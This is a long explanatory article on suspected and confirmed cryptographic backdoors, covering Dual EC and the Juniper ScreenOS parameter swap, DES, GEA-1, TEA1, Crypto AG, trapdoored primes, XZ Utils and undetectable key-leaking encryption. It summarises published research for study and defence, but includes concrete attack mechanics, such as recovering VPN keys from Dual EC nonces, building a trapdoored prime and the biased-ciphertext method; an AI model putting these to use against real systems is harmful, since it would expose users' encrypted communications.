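Even then NIST did not say that Dual EC had a backdoor. Its 2015 announcement referred to "concerns that it might contain a weakness that attackers could exploit". A bulletin that August, edited by Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015), referred similarly to "public concerns". Barker had signed the 2007 letter that declined to withdraw the algorithm for lack of evidence. The mathematics had not changed since then and nobody had produced d, but NIST now accepted a loss of confidence as enough reason to remove a generator, after leaked documents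 had given the public cause to distrust the agency that supplied Dual EC.

### How strong the case is

Nobody in the dispute denies the mathematical proof that Dual EC could contain a trapdoor. The evidence on whether the NSA held the secret value d concerns what people did, and it varies in quality.

The reporters' statement that memos appear to confirm a deliberate weakness is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to check. The emails and Kelsey's accounts are easier to check, but they establish only that the NSA generated Dual EC's points and discouraged the safer alternative. The evidence for the RSA contract comes from two unnamed sources, although RSA has not denied the payment.

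Each of these has a possible innocent explanation. The reporters may have read too much into the memos, the agency may have destroyed the private key, and it may have paid RSA only to promote an algorithm that it liked. But the memos, the emails and the account of the contract reached the public by different routes, so a mistake in one would not explain the others. All three make sense if the NSA designed a generator that it could predict and then worked to spread it, while an innocent reading needs a separate explanation for each. The NSA therefore very likely held d, but the public record does not prove it. Proof would be simple if anyone published d, because a single multiplication would show whether dQ equals P.

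There is no comparable evidence that the NSA ever used the trapdoor. The leaked documents described growing success against virtual private networks and SSL, the forerunner of TLS, but the reporters did not connect any of it with Dual EC. A decrypted connection would not by itself point to Dual EC, because the agency had other ways to read protected messages. Ball and colleagues reported that it broke into computers to copy messages before they were encrypted, and kept a database of keys for commercial products, many of them probably stolen from company servers.

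The NSA also carefully hid such methods. According to the same report, it shared decrypted messages with other agencies only if it could have obtained the keys by legal means. The agencies could lose the capability if even the "fact of" decryption were revealed, according to a British document. If the NSA did read traffic through Dual EC, these precautions would have kept the evidence out of court and other public records, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that it never did.

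## What happened when an outsider replaced Juniper's Dual EC parameter?

The clearest case of someone taking over Dual EC's trapdoor in a commercial product involved NetScreen firewalls, sold by the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks. These firewalls control the traffic entering an organisation's network and run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites such as a branch office and its headquarters. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q in Juniper's source code, and Juniper shipped the intruder's version to customers for three years.

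### Juniper's two safeguards

After the Snowden reports, Juniper published a support article in October 2013 arguing that its use of Dual EC was safe. ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of NIST's. It also fed Dual EC's output into a second generator, ANSI X9.31, which was supposed to produce the random numbers the device used. The trapdoor only works on raw Dual EC output, so this second step should have blocked it.

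The first safeguard fails if anyone kept the trapdoor number for Juniper's Q. Matthew Green pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that Juniper could have ruled this out by hashing an English phrase to generate Q. Juniper has never explained how it chose Q.

The second safeguard did not work at all. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, describe an analysis of dozens of ScreenOS versions that they first published in 2016. (The team included Green and Eric Rescorla, co-author of the Extended Random draft.) They translated the firmware back into readable code and found that its random number routine was meant to work like this:

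1. Set a counter to 0.
2. Call a second routine, which fills a 32-byte buffer with Dual EC output and copies those bytes to X9.31 as its new seed and key.
3. Run X9.31 repeatedly. Each run overwrites eight bytes of the buffer and adds 8 to the counter, and the loop stops when the counter reaches 32.

However, the two routines shared the counter, and the second one left it at 32. The loop in step 3 therefore exited before its first iteration, and X9.31 never ran. The buffer still held 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output, which the device then used as its random numbers.

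The previous version, ScreenOS 6.1, kept the counter private to the main routine and reseeded X9.31 only once every 10,000 calls, without using Dual EC. Version 6.2 reseeded on every call by default, so the error took effect every time.

The mistake was hard to see. Willem Pinckaers spotted it in December 2015, after several experienced researchers had missed it even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug. An accredited laboratory had also certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

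### How the nonce gave the state away

Two devices set up a VPN connection with a handshake called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). Each sends a Diffie-Hellman public value and a nonce, a random number meant for one use. In most configurations, an eavesdropper can read the first nonce and, as in the TLS attacks, may be able to use it to recover the firewall's private Diffie-Hellman number.

This is practical only if the nonce is long enough. IKE allows anything from 8 to 256 bytes, and most devices on the internet use 20, as ScreenOS 6.1 did. With a 20-byte nonce, the attacker would have to guess the other 12 bytes of the x-coordinate, which means 2^96 possibilities. ScreenOS 6.2 sent 32 bytes, a full 30-byte Dual EC block and two bytes of the next, which left only 2^16 possibilities. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage to a nonce longer than 20 bytes.

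As with SChannel, the order in which the device generates its private number and nonce matters. If it generates the private number first, the attacker needs a nonce from an earlier handshake. The code that assembles the handshake message handles the Diffie-Hellman value first, so a single recorded connection might seem insufficient.

ScreenOS 6.2 generated nonces in advance and kept them in a queue, which it filled before the queues of Diffie-Hellman private numbers. In a simple configuration, the first four outputs after start-up become nonces and the next two become private numbers. The first exchange uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its private number. The device then generates outputs 7 and 8 as replacements, and the next exchange uses outputs 2 and 6. In both exchanges the nonce is generated before the private number, so an attacker needs to record only one connection. The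 order can reverse if, for example, a queue runs empty.

With the private number, the attacker can usually compute the keys for the first phase of IKE, decrypt the second phase, and repeat the attack to get the keys that protect the VPN traffic. Some settings of the older protocol version, IKEv1, make this harder, but none in the newer IKEv2 do. In IKEv1, if the two sides authenticate with a shared password, the attacker needs that too, though he can guess a weak one offline. The attack fails if they encrypt their nonces.

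### The test on a real firewall

The researchers did not know the trapdoor number for Juniper's Q, so they bought a Juniper firewall and replaced the Q in its firmware with one whose trapdoor number they knew. They also changed the matching answers in the firmware's self-test and a checksum. They then set up three VPN connections: IKEv1 with a shared password, IKEv1 with a signing certificate, and IKEv2 with a shared password. They recorded the traffic and decrypted each connection using only its own packets.

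Whoever chose Q could therefore have read VPN traffic from these devices. The test cannot show whether anyone kept the trapdoor number for the Q that Juniper shipped in 2008.

The history of the software raises the same question. Version 6.2 introduced Dual EC, the constant reseeding, the shared counter, the longer nonce and the nonce queue all at once. The attack needs the first four, and the nonce queue often lets it work on a single connection. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all five changes.

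This combination is suspicious, but some of the changes have ordinary explanations. A queue of ready-made nonces shortens the delay when a connection starts. The 32-byte buffer is exactly the size of the seed and key that X9.31 needs, which may be why the programmers chose it. Programmers also often change many things at once when they rewrite a subsystem. The firmware alone isn't enough to determine what they intended, and Juniper has not released the internal records that might be.

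### The change of 2012

Sometime before August 2012, someone altered the ScreenOS source code. Judging from Juniper's later patches, the intruder changed only the 32-byte x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in the Dual EC self-test. The software computed the y-coordinate. Everything else the attack needed had been in place since 2008.

The small curve used earlier to explain Dual EC shows how replacing Q lets an intruder recover the generator's state and stops the previous key holder from doing so. In that example, P = (10, 6), Q = (5, 1) and the trapdoor number is 3. An intruder replaces Q with 2P = (16, 13), for which the trapdoor number is 10. From state 5, the generator now outputs 13 and moves to state 3. The intruder multiplies the point (13, 7) by 10 and gets state 3. The previous key holder multiplies it by 3 and gets 9, which is wrong.

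Tests of the output could not have revealed the swap, because the new output looks as random as the old to anyone without the trapdoor number. Juniper apparently did not know about the swap. In its 2013 article, it assured customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points, but the versions current at the time contained the intruder's.

### How researchers found the constant

Juniper disclosed the intrusion on 17 December 2015. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®*, Worrall (2015), the company's chief information officer, wrote that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" that could allow an attacker to log in as an administrator and to decrypt VPN connections. Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting it. That was weak reassurance, since Juniper wrote of the VPN flaw in its own advisory that "There is no way to detect that this vulnerability was exploited" (quoted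 in CERT Coordination Center, *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities*, 2015).

Juniper did not say what the unauthorized code was, so outsiders compared the firmware from before and after the repair. The company had made this easier by reissuing older versions with only the bad code removed. According to the security company Rapid7 (2015), these versions were the best to study because they had so few other changes.

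ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post written two days after the announcement, describes how the researchers used Twitter to work out what had changed. Comparing the text in the two versions showed that one long number was different. The five numbers just before it were standard constants of the P-256 curve, so the changed one probably had a cryptographic purpose too. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann found that the software treated it as the x-coordinate of a point. At first it looked like a public key, but it was unclear how replacing one would let someone decrypt recorded traffic. Weinmann then found the error message "EC PRNG KAT failure", which refers to an elliptic-curve random number generator's self-test. That pointed to Dual EC, and Juniper's 2013 article confirmed that ScreenOS used it.

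The administrator login was a separate backdoor that used a fixed password hidden in the code. The security company Fox-IT said it found the password in six hours. Since October 2025, a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities has included the password flaw, according to NIST's *CVE-2015-7755*. That listing is not evidence that anyone used the altered Q.

Juniper's first patch kept Dual EC and put back the old Q. This shut out the intruder but would also have restored access for anyone who held the trapdoor number for that Q. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, maintained that Dual EC with Juniper's own points was good enough, but promised to replace both generators within months. Menn (2016), in *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency*, reported that the promise came a day after cryptographers presented their findings at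 Stanford University about the 2008 changes.

### Who asked for Dual EC

In June 2020 three senators and thirteen members of the House of Representatives, led by Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Juniper because it had still not published the results of its investigation. In their letter, reposted by cyberwar.nl (2020), they asked who generated Juniper's original Q, why the nonce grew to 32 bytes, and why Juniper left Dual EC out of its 2009 application for federal certification although it listed other approved algorithms. Certification required NIST's points, so Juniper's version could not have qualified.

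In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) answered none of these questions. It blamed the intrusion on an unnamed "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and said that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" it. Green told CyberScoop (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*) that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break in. But once inside, they apparently altered it to spy on customers.

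The letter says that Juniper relied on NIST's standards and does not mention a customer request. However, Reuters' *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020) described a 2016 message in which Juniper told a security researcher, Andy Isaacson, that it had added Dual EC because of a "customer requirement". In January 2021, lawmakers wrote to the NSA that Juniper had confirmed adding it "at the request of a customer", according to Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*. Juniper would not say who the customer was or whether it was a government agency. According to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015*, Juniper said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

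The lawmakers asked the NSA whether it had made the request, and whether it had also asked for the different Q. They wanted to see a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's office in 2018. The agency later said it could not find the report.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. Its unnamed sources, a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, had taken part in the decision or heard about it from others. They said the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew of the suspected backdoor. The Pentagon would not discuss its dealings with Juniper.

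This fits Juniper's own admission, but it doesn't explain why NetScreen used a different Q. A Q chosen by Juniper would have kept the NSA from reading NetScreen traffic unless someone gave the agency the trapdoor number. The NSA may have supplied that Q, but Bloomberg doesn't report any of its sources saying so.

### Who changed the constant

Bloomberg also identified the intruders as APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Its sources were two unnamed people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that its reporters read but did not publish. By this account, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. They soon returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed the first break-in at the time but thought it was an attempt to steal trade secrets.

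Two unnamed people had already told Reuters that investigators blamed the Chinese government. These accounts may all come from the same investigation, so they are not independent confirmation. The dates also conflict, since Bloomberg says the hackers added the password in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version they date to April 2013. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. As of January 2021, the US government had not publicly said who was responsible, and Bloomberg reported that no victims other than Juniper had come forward.

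### The limits of exclusivity

Someone who can rewrite the software can replace the public constant, Q, with one whose matching secret only they know. The intruder therefore did not have to solve a discrete logarithm or steal anyone's key. The mathematics still stopped people who could only read the software from using the backdoor, but it gave no protection against someone who could change the software. American intelligence agencies call a capability that only they can use NOBUS, for "nobody but us", but in ScreenOS that exclusive access belonged to whoever had last set Q.

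Someone who could alter Juniper's source code could have planted a backdoor even without Dual EC, as the hidden password shows. But Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding secret decryption to a product that lacks it usually takes extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Juniper's product already had the code for this, so the intruder only had to replace a few constants. The researchers see this as an added danger for any system that gives the authorities a key to encrypted traffic, because its operators have to stop anyone from replacing the public key as well as keep the private key secret.

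## How have other suspected cryptographic backdoors turned out?

Critics suspected a backdoor in Dual EC in 2007, and later evidence showed they were very likely right. Cryptographers have had similar suspicions about other systems since the 1970s. At least one famous suspicion was wrong, several were right, and some are unresolved because nobody has found an attack or explained the design.

### A suspicion that proved wrong

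The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles each 64-bit block of a message in 16 rounds. In every round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, so without them an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. IBM designed the cipher, but its unexplained S-boxes made many people suspect the NSA of sabotage.

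In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir (1990) published a new attack that made it possible to test this suspicion. The attacker encrypts two messages with a known difference and follows that difference through the rounds. An S-box receives message bits XORed with key bits k. If the two messages have bits a and b at that point, both are XORed with the same k, so the key cancels out: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs differ without knowing the key. If an S-box often turns that input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can predict the difference's path through the cipher. Pairs of messages that follow the predicted path reveal information about the key.

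The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was also faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 rounds. To break the full 16 rounds, a later version of the attack needed a machine that held the secret key to encrypt about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, which is more than a million gigabytes of data.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis because IBM's designers knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to withstand it, as Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. One of their design rules was that, for any input difference, at most eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference could produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction about one S-box is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules spread the difference across many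 S-boxes, so the attacker has to be right many times in a row. IBM kept these rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

Coppersmith was not a neutral source, since he helped design the S-boxes and admitted to strong opinions about DES. But anyone can check his rules against the published tables, and outsiders had already worked out several of the rules. The tables could still have some other hidden weakness, though the rules offer an innocent explanation for both the strange tables and the secrecy.

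The NSA's influence on the key length was less innocent. Azizisearch's *Data Encryption Standard*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes an account in which the agency helped strengthen DES against everything except brute force, a search through all possible keys. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the search, so the compromise made it 256 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. The important weakness was therefore the published key length, which critics had also attacked at the time and which anyone with enough computing power could exploit.

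### Two ciphers weakened for export

A designer can also weaken a key without changing its advertised length. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) did this with GEA-1, a 1998 cipher that protected data between mobile phones and base stations. GEA-1 takes a 64-bit key, and ETSI kept the algorithm secret. Two researchers demonstrated an attack on stage in 2011 but didn't publish the details. An anonymous source later gave the algorithm to Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, who published the first full public analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021).

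GEA-1 mixes the key with some public values to make a 64-bit seed. It loads the seed into three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits, and combines their outputs into a keystream that encrypts the message. Registers A and C together hold 64 bits, so they should have close to 2^64 possible starting states. But they have only 2^40, because 24 bits' worth of the seed has no effect on either register.

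The attacker first makes a 44.5 GiB table of the possible outputs of B. He then tries each of the 2^40 states of A and C, works out what B must have produced to give the observed keystream, and looks for that output in the table. He needs only 65 bits of known keystream. Once the table was ready, the researchers' attack took 25 minutes on a cluster with four processors.

The researchers then tested whether this could have happened by accident by generating a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C. In every pair, at most nine bits' worth of the seed affected neither register, compared with 24 in GEA-1. The number of pairs fell to about a quarter with each additional bit. If that trend continued, a result as extreme as GEA-1's would occur less than once in 10^14 pairs. A designer could easily miss such a flaw, since each register looks sound on its own, but would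 be very unlikely to create it by chance.

According to ETSI's design report, the cipher had to be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time. The researchers also point to a 1998 French decree that relaxed some rules for ciphers whose keys could be found in at most 2^40 trials. That figure matches GEA-1's strength, although the exemption did not cover export and ETSI's requirements did not specify a number. After the paper came out, an ETSI spokesperson confirmed that the weakness was deliberate, saying in Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, "We followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1."

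GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1, was also weak, but the researchers found no sign of intent. Their attack on GEA-2 takes about 2^45 operations and needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream, which is much harder to get. Amzaleg and Dinur (2022), in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, likewise call only the GEA-1 weakness "presumably hidden intentionally". A successful attack therefore does not prove sabotage, and for GEA-1 the proof came from the cipher's improbable structure and ETSI's admission.

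ETSI banned GEA-1 from mobile phones in 2013, but the researchers still found it in several modern models. ETSI then decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2 as well, according to HGI's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*, a press release from Ruhr University Bochum.

ETSI also maintains TETRA, a radio standard used worldwide by police forces, emergency services and infrastructure operators. Its ciphers stayed secret for more than two decades. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of them from a Motorola radio and its firmware. They found that one, TEA1, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. A single graphics card could try all the compressed keys in 52 seconds, so an eavesdropper could decrypt live or recorded traffic. With compressed keys from three radio channels, the researchers could recover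 the full 80-bit key in another seven minutes.

### When is a weakness a backdoor?

Meijer and colleagues call the compression "obviously deliberate". In a statement with a TETRA trade association, ETSI (2023) replied that export controls had determined the encryption's strength and that it "does not consider that this constitutes a 'backdoor'". It added that the standards had been specified "together with national security agencies" and that it knew of no attacks on working networks.

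The dispute over TEA1 is partly about whether its weakness was secret. In Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*, Bokslag says ETSI argues that TEA1 was subject to export controls and so was not covertly weakened. He replies that intentionally weakening a cipher without informing the public seems to be what "backdoor" means. Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, called ETSI's explanation "the very definition of a backdoor".

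The researchers have the better argument on secrecy. Export rules were public, but a buyer who saw an 80-bit key could not tell that TEA1 used only 32 bits of it. Manufacturers could see the algorithm only under a non-disclosure agreement. An ETSI representative told Zetter, in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, that export rules constrained TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3. Yet TEA2 and TEA3 use all 80 bits of the key, and ETSI restricts who may use them.

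Neither GEA-1 nor TEA1 contains an asymmetric backdoor. Anyone who learns either algorithm can exploit it, including a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Both weaknesses relied on the secrecy of the algorithm, which ended when a source disclosed GEA-1 and a team extracted TEA1 from a radio.

### A supplier owned by intelligence services

For much of the twentieth century, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Suspicion that the machines were rigged grew after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for about nine months. The company denied rigging them.

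In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. The internal histories they relied on, which came from the two agencies, said the owners had arranged for many customers to receive machines whose messages the agencies could read. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The agencies declined to comment, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later in 2020 confirmed the foreign ownership and found that Swiss intelligence had known about it since 1993.

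Crypto AG's customers mistakenly trusted that the company was independent. Mathematical analysis might have revealed a machine's weakness, but it could not have revealed who owned the company. Meijer and colleagues cite Crypto AG as an example of how keeping ciphers secret can leave weak ones in use for decades.

### Structure that nobody has explained

Some designs look suspicious even though no one has found an attack on them. The Russian cipher Kuznyechik and hash function Streebog share an S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. About 10^507 such tables are possible. The designers said they found theirs by randomised search and built in no hidden structure.

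In 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko showed that the S-box had a compact mathematical description, which a random one would almost certainly lack. In 2019 Perrin found a simpler description, showing that the S-box divides the possible inputs into groups and sends each group to a matching, highly regular group of outputs. He argued that the designers must have done this on purpose, but he could not turn it into an attack. The structure is good evidence that the designers' account is wrong or incomplete, but much weaker evidence of a backdoor, because designers also use algebraic structure to make ciphers efficient.

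The TETRA cipher TEA3 has a smaller oddity in its S-box, which gives the same output for two inputs and never produces one of the possible values. The repeated value and the missing one differ by a single bit, so this could be a copying error. ETSI said that the 2023 research had found no weakness in TEA3, but Meijer and colleagues said the effect was unclear and advised against using TEA3 until someone had studied it further.

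The NSA supplied a seed for each of the elliptic curves that NIST published around 2000, including P-256, and a public hash function turns the seed into one of the curve's coefficients. This prevents a designer from choosing the coefficient directly. But if the NSA knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until it found a weak curve, and the published seed would look like any other. Some people recall that Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds by hashing English sentences, but nobody has published the sentences.

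No one has found such a weakness in the NIST curves, and this suspicion is separate from the one about Dual EC's points. NIST left its choices unexplained, and Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) note in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* that France and China standardised curves without justifying their parameters at all.

### A trapdoor in a prime number

Fried and colleagues studied a similar problem with the large primes that many users share for Diffie-Hellman and DSA. When the US government proposed DSA in 1991, critics warned that someone could choose a prime that made private keys easier to compute. Most experts on a panel at a 1992 conference thought such a trapdoor would be difficult to hide.

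The number field sieve is the fastest known method for computing discrete logarithms modulo a large prime p. It starts from two polynomials that share a root modulo p. The attacker uses them to generate many pairs of integers and keeps the pairs in which both integers are products of small primes. Each of these pairs gives an equation, and with enough equations he can compute logarithms modulo p. Polynomials with small coefficients save a great deal of time because they generate smaller integers, which are more likely to be products of small primes. A designer can build such polynomials into a prime, but no one knows how to find equally good ones for an ordinary prime.

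The designer starts with the polynomials and computes the prime from them. In a small example, f(x) = x² + x + 3 and g(x) = 7x − 4. The polynomial g is zero at x = 4/7. Putting 4/7 into f and multiplying by 49 to clear the fractions gives 16 + 28 + 147 = 191, which is prime. Modulo 191, 4/7 equals 137, and both polynomials are zero there. The designer publishes 191 and keeps f and g secret.

For their real trapdoor, the researchers used a polynomial of degree six with coefficients of at most 11 bits, and a linear polynomial with two 51-digit coefficients. Together these gave a 1,024-bit prime that looked like any other DSA prime. Finding it took 12 core-hours of computation.

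The researchers then used the trapdoor to compute discrete logarithms. The main computation took about two months, or the equivalent of 400 years on a single core. It depends only on the prime, so an attacker needs to do it only once. Each individual logarithm then took 80 minutes, which is about how long an attacker would need to find the private key of anyone who used the prime. By comparison, a 2016 record for an ordinary 768-bit prime took about 5,000 core-years. Estimates for an ordinary 1,024-bit prime suggested that an attacker would need special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

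Someone who guesses the right f can quickly confirm it by testing whether one of its roots modulo p equals a fraction with a fairly small numerator and denominator. But there are slightly more than 2^80 polynomials of the size the researchers used. A general attack on their DSA prime also takes about 2^80 steps, each requiring less computation than testing one polynomial. Searching for the trapdoor is therefore at least as hard as breaking the keys without it. The researchers looked for a faster way to detect it but neither found one nor proved that none exists. In 1992, DSA primes were to have only 512 bits, so there were far fewer useful polynomials and such a search was more realistic.

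The researchers also checked more than two million primes from web servers, SSH servers and a public database of encryption keys. They found a few primes with an obvious special form, such as one just below 2^1024, but no hidden trapdoors. Their search could only have found carelessly hidden trapdoors, and they say they "cannot rule out" others. Many primes in use have no documented origin. About 900,000 web servers used primes from one internet document that gives no seeds for them. In 2015 the main international association of cryptologists elected its board with voting software whose default prime was also unexplained.

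A trapdoor in a 2,048-bit prime would be much less useful today. The researchers estimate that exploiting it would take about 16 million times as much work as their own computation.

### Half a second

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor hid it carefully, but it slowed down logins. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the compression package for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, this person released two versions with hidden code that could run an attacker's commands on computers with a common remote login program. Most of the code was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases.

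Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March 2024. By then the tampered versions had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but few stable ones.

The backdoor required the attacker's signature, so a scanner without the private key could not have triggered it by sending commands. But its code still had to run on the victim's machine, and Freund could measure the time this took. Changing a constant, as the intruder did at Juniper, causes no such delay.

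### The cases compared

| Case | Reason for suspicion | Main evidence | Supplier's answer | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | Unexplained tables, NSA involvement | The tables resist differential cryptanalysis | Secrecy protected knowledge of the attack | Suspicion wrong, but the key was too short |
| GEA-1 | Secret design, export rules, 2011 demonstration | 64-bit key gives 40-bit security, and chance is a very unlikely cause | Export rules limited its strength | Deliberate weakness confirmed |
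| TEA1 | Secret design | 80-bit key compressed to 32 bits | Export rules applied, not a "backdoor" | Deliberate weakness, dispute over the word |
| Crypto AG | Arrest of a salesman, earlier reports | Agency histories, Swiss inquiry | Denied rigging machines | Secret ownership and rigged machines confirmed |
| Kuznyechik and Streebog | Hidden structure in the S-box | Compact description that chance would not produce | Randomised search | Structure unexplained, no known attack |
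| NIST curves | Unexplained NSA seeds | None beyond the missing explanation | No full account of the seeds | Open, no known attack |
| Trapdoored primes | Shared primes of unknown origin | Working example by Fried and colleagues | No particular supplier accused | Possible, none found in use |
| XZ Utils | Slow logins | The hidden code itself | Project removed the code | Backdoor confirmed, author unknown |

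### The cases that are missing

These cases show that an unexplained constant does not prove a designer planted a backdoor. The designers of DES kept their reasons secret, but they had strengthened the cipher. The NSA also kept secret how it generated Dual EC's points, and it very likely held the trapdoor. Suspicion is better supported when someone can describe the exact weakness and show that it is unlikely to be an accident, as researchers did for GEA-1.

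The table contains only cases that attracted attention, so it cannot show how often suspicions are right or how common backdoors are. The confirmed cases became known because something went wrong for the people hiding them. A source handed over the GEA-1 algorithm, researchers broke into a radio to extract TEA1, reporters obtained histories of Crypto AG, and a careful engineer noticed that the XZ Utils backdoor was slowing a computer.

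Weaknesses like those in GEA-1 and TEA1 are also easier to confirm, because any researcher with the algorithm can demonstrate the attack. Outsiders can't do the same for a well-made asymmetric backdoor. If the designer of a trapdoored prime destroyed all records except the polynomials and used them quietly, investigators probably couldn't distinguish the prime from one without a trapdoor. The list therefore probably includes too few asymmetric backdoors, but nobody can tell how many are missing.

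Long delays in disclosure also hide cases. GEA-1 was 23 years old when its analysis appeared, and Crypto AG's secret owners held the company for almost half a century before selling it. Researchers who find a weakness may choose not to publish it. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers in Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it.

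Mistaken suspicions are probably missing from the record too. DES was cleared only because outsiders rediscovered a secret attack and a designer then explained his work. Most suspected designers can't expect to be cleared that way. If the NIST curves were generated honestly but the NSA has lost the sentences used to produce the seeds, the agency may be unable to prove that it did nothing wrong.

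## What can testing detect, and which defences work without detection?

The confirmed backdoors were discovered through leaks, reverse engineering or luck, not through statistical tests on a product's output. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway gave a mathematical reason for this in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014). They proved that ordinary encryption software can be tampered with to leak its user's key through messages that no efficient test can distinguish from those from the untampered software. They also showed how to design encryption that prevents a tampered program from leaking the key this way.

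### Leaking a key one bit at a time

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The attacker replaces the sender's encryption program with one that contains a key of his own. The receiver still has an unmodified program, so the altered messages must decrypt normally or the users will notice.

Most encryption schemes add fresh randomness to each message, often as a random number sent unencrypted with it. The simplest attack replaces the first of these numbers with the user's key, encrypted under the attacker's key. The result looks random, but someone who resets the machine will see the same number again. A subtler version, which needs no memory, encrypts one randomly chosen bit of the user's key for each message, along with the bit's position and some random padding. The attacker needs about 620 messages to collect a 128-bit key.

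Some schemes never reveal their random numbers, so Bellare and colleagues devised a more general method, the biased-ciphertext attack. It uses a keyed function F that turns a ciphertext into a single bit. Without the attacker's key, F's results look like coin tosses. To leak the next bit of the user's key, the program does the following:

1. It encrypts the message with fresh randomness.
2. It applies F to the ciphertext, together with a message counter and the user's identity.
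3. If the result equals the next bit of the key, it sends the ciphertext. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

This takes two tries on average. The attacker applies F to each ciphertext he intercepts, and after 128 messages he has the whole key.

Suppose a message has four valid ciphertexts, A, B, C and D, and F gives 1 for B and C and 0 for the others. If the next key bit is 1, the program picks B or C at random. An auditor who sees C learns nothing, because an honest program would also send C a quarter of the time. Encrypting the same message again doesn't help the auditor, because the counter has changed, so F sorts the four ciphertexts differently. The program can't signal the key bit only when F gives the wrong bit for all four ciphertexts, which happens one time in 16.

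With more randomness, this flaw becomes negligible. If a scheme can choose among d random values for each message, and each gives a different ciphertext, the auditor's advantage after q tests is at most q/2^d, plus his advantage in distinguishing F from a truly random function. Seven random bits give d = 128, so a million tests add at most about 3 in 10^33. This holds even if the auditor chooses the messages and knows the users' keys. To do better, he would have to break F or reverse-engineer the program.

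Anyone who reverse-engineers this basic version finds the attacker's key and can use it. Bellare and colleagues note that embedding a public key instead would keep access exclusive to the attacker, as in Young and Yung's attacks.

### Encryption with nothing left to choose

The attack works only if a message has more than one valid ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues therefore studied schemes with unique ciphertexts, in which the receiver's program accepts only one ciphertext for a given key, message and point in the conversation. If a tampered program's messages always decrypt correctly, it must send exactly what an untampered program would. The attacker's advantage is then zero, and the proof does not assume that any computational problem is hard.

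A tampered program can leak the key even if the honest program uses no randomness. Suppose the honest program ends every ciphertext with a zero byte that the receiver ignores. A tampered program can put eight bits of the key there instead, and the message will still decrypt. If the scheme had unique ciphertexts, the receiver would reject the altered ciphertext.

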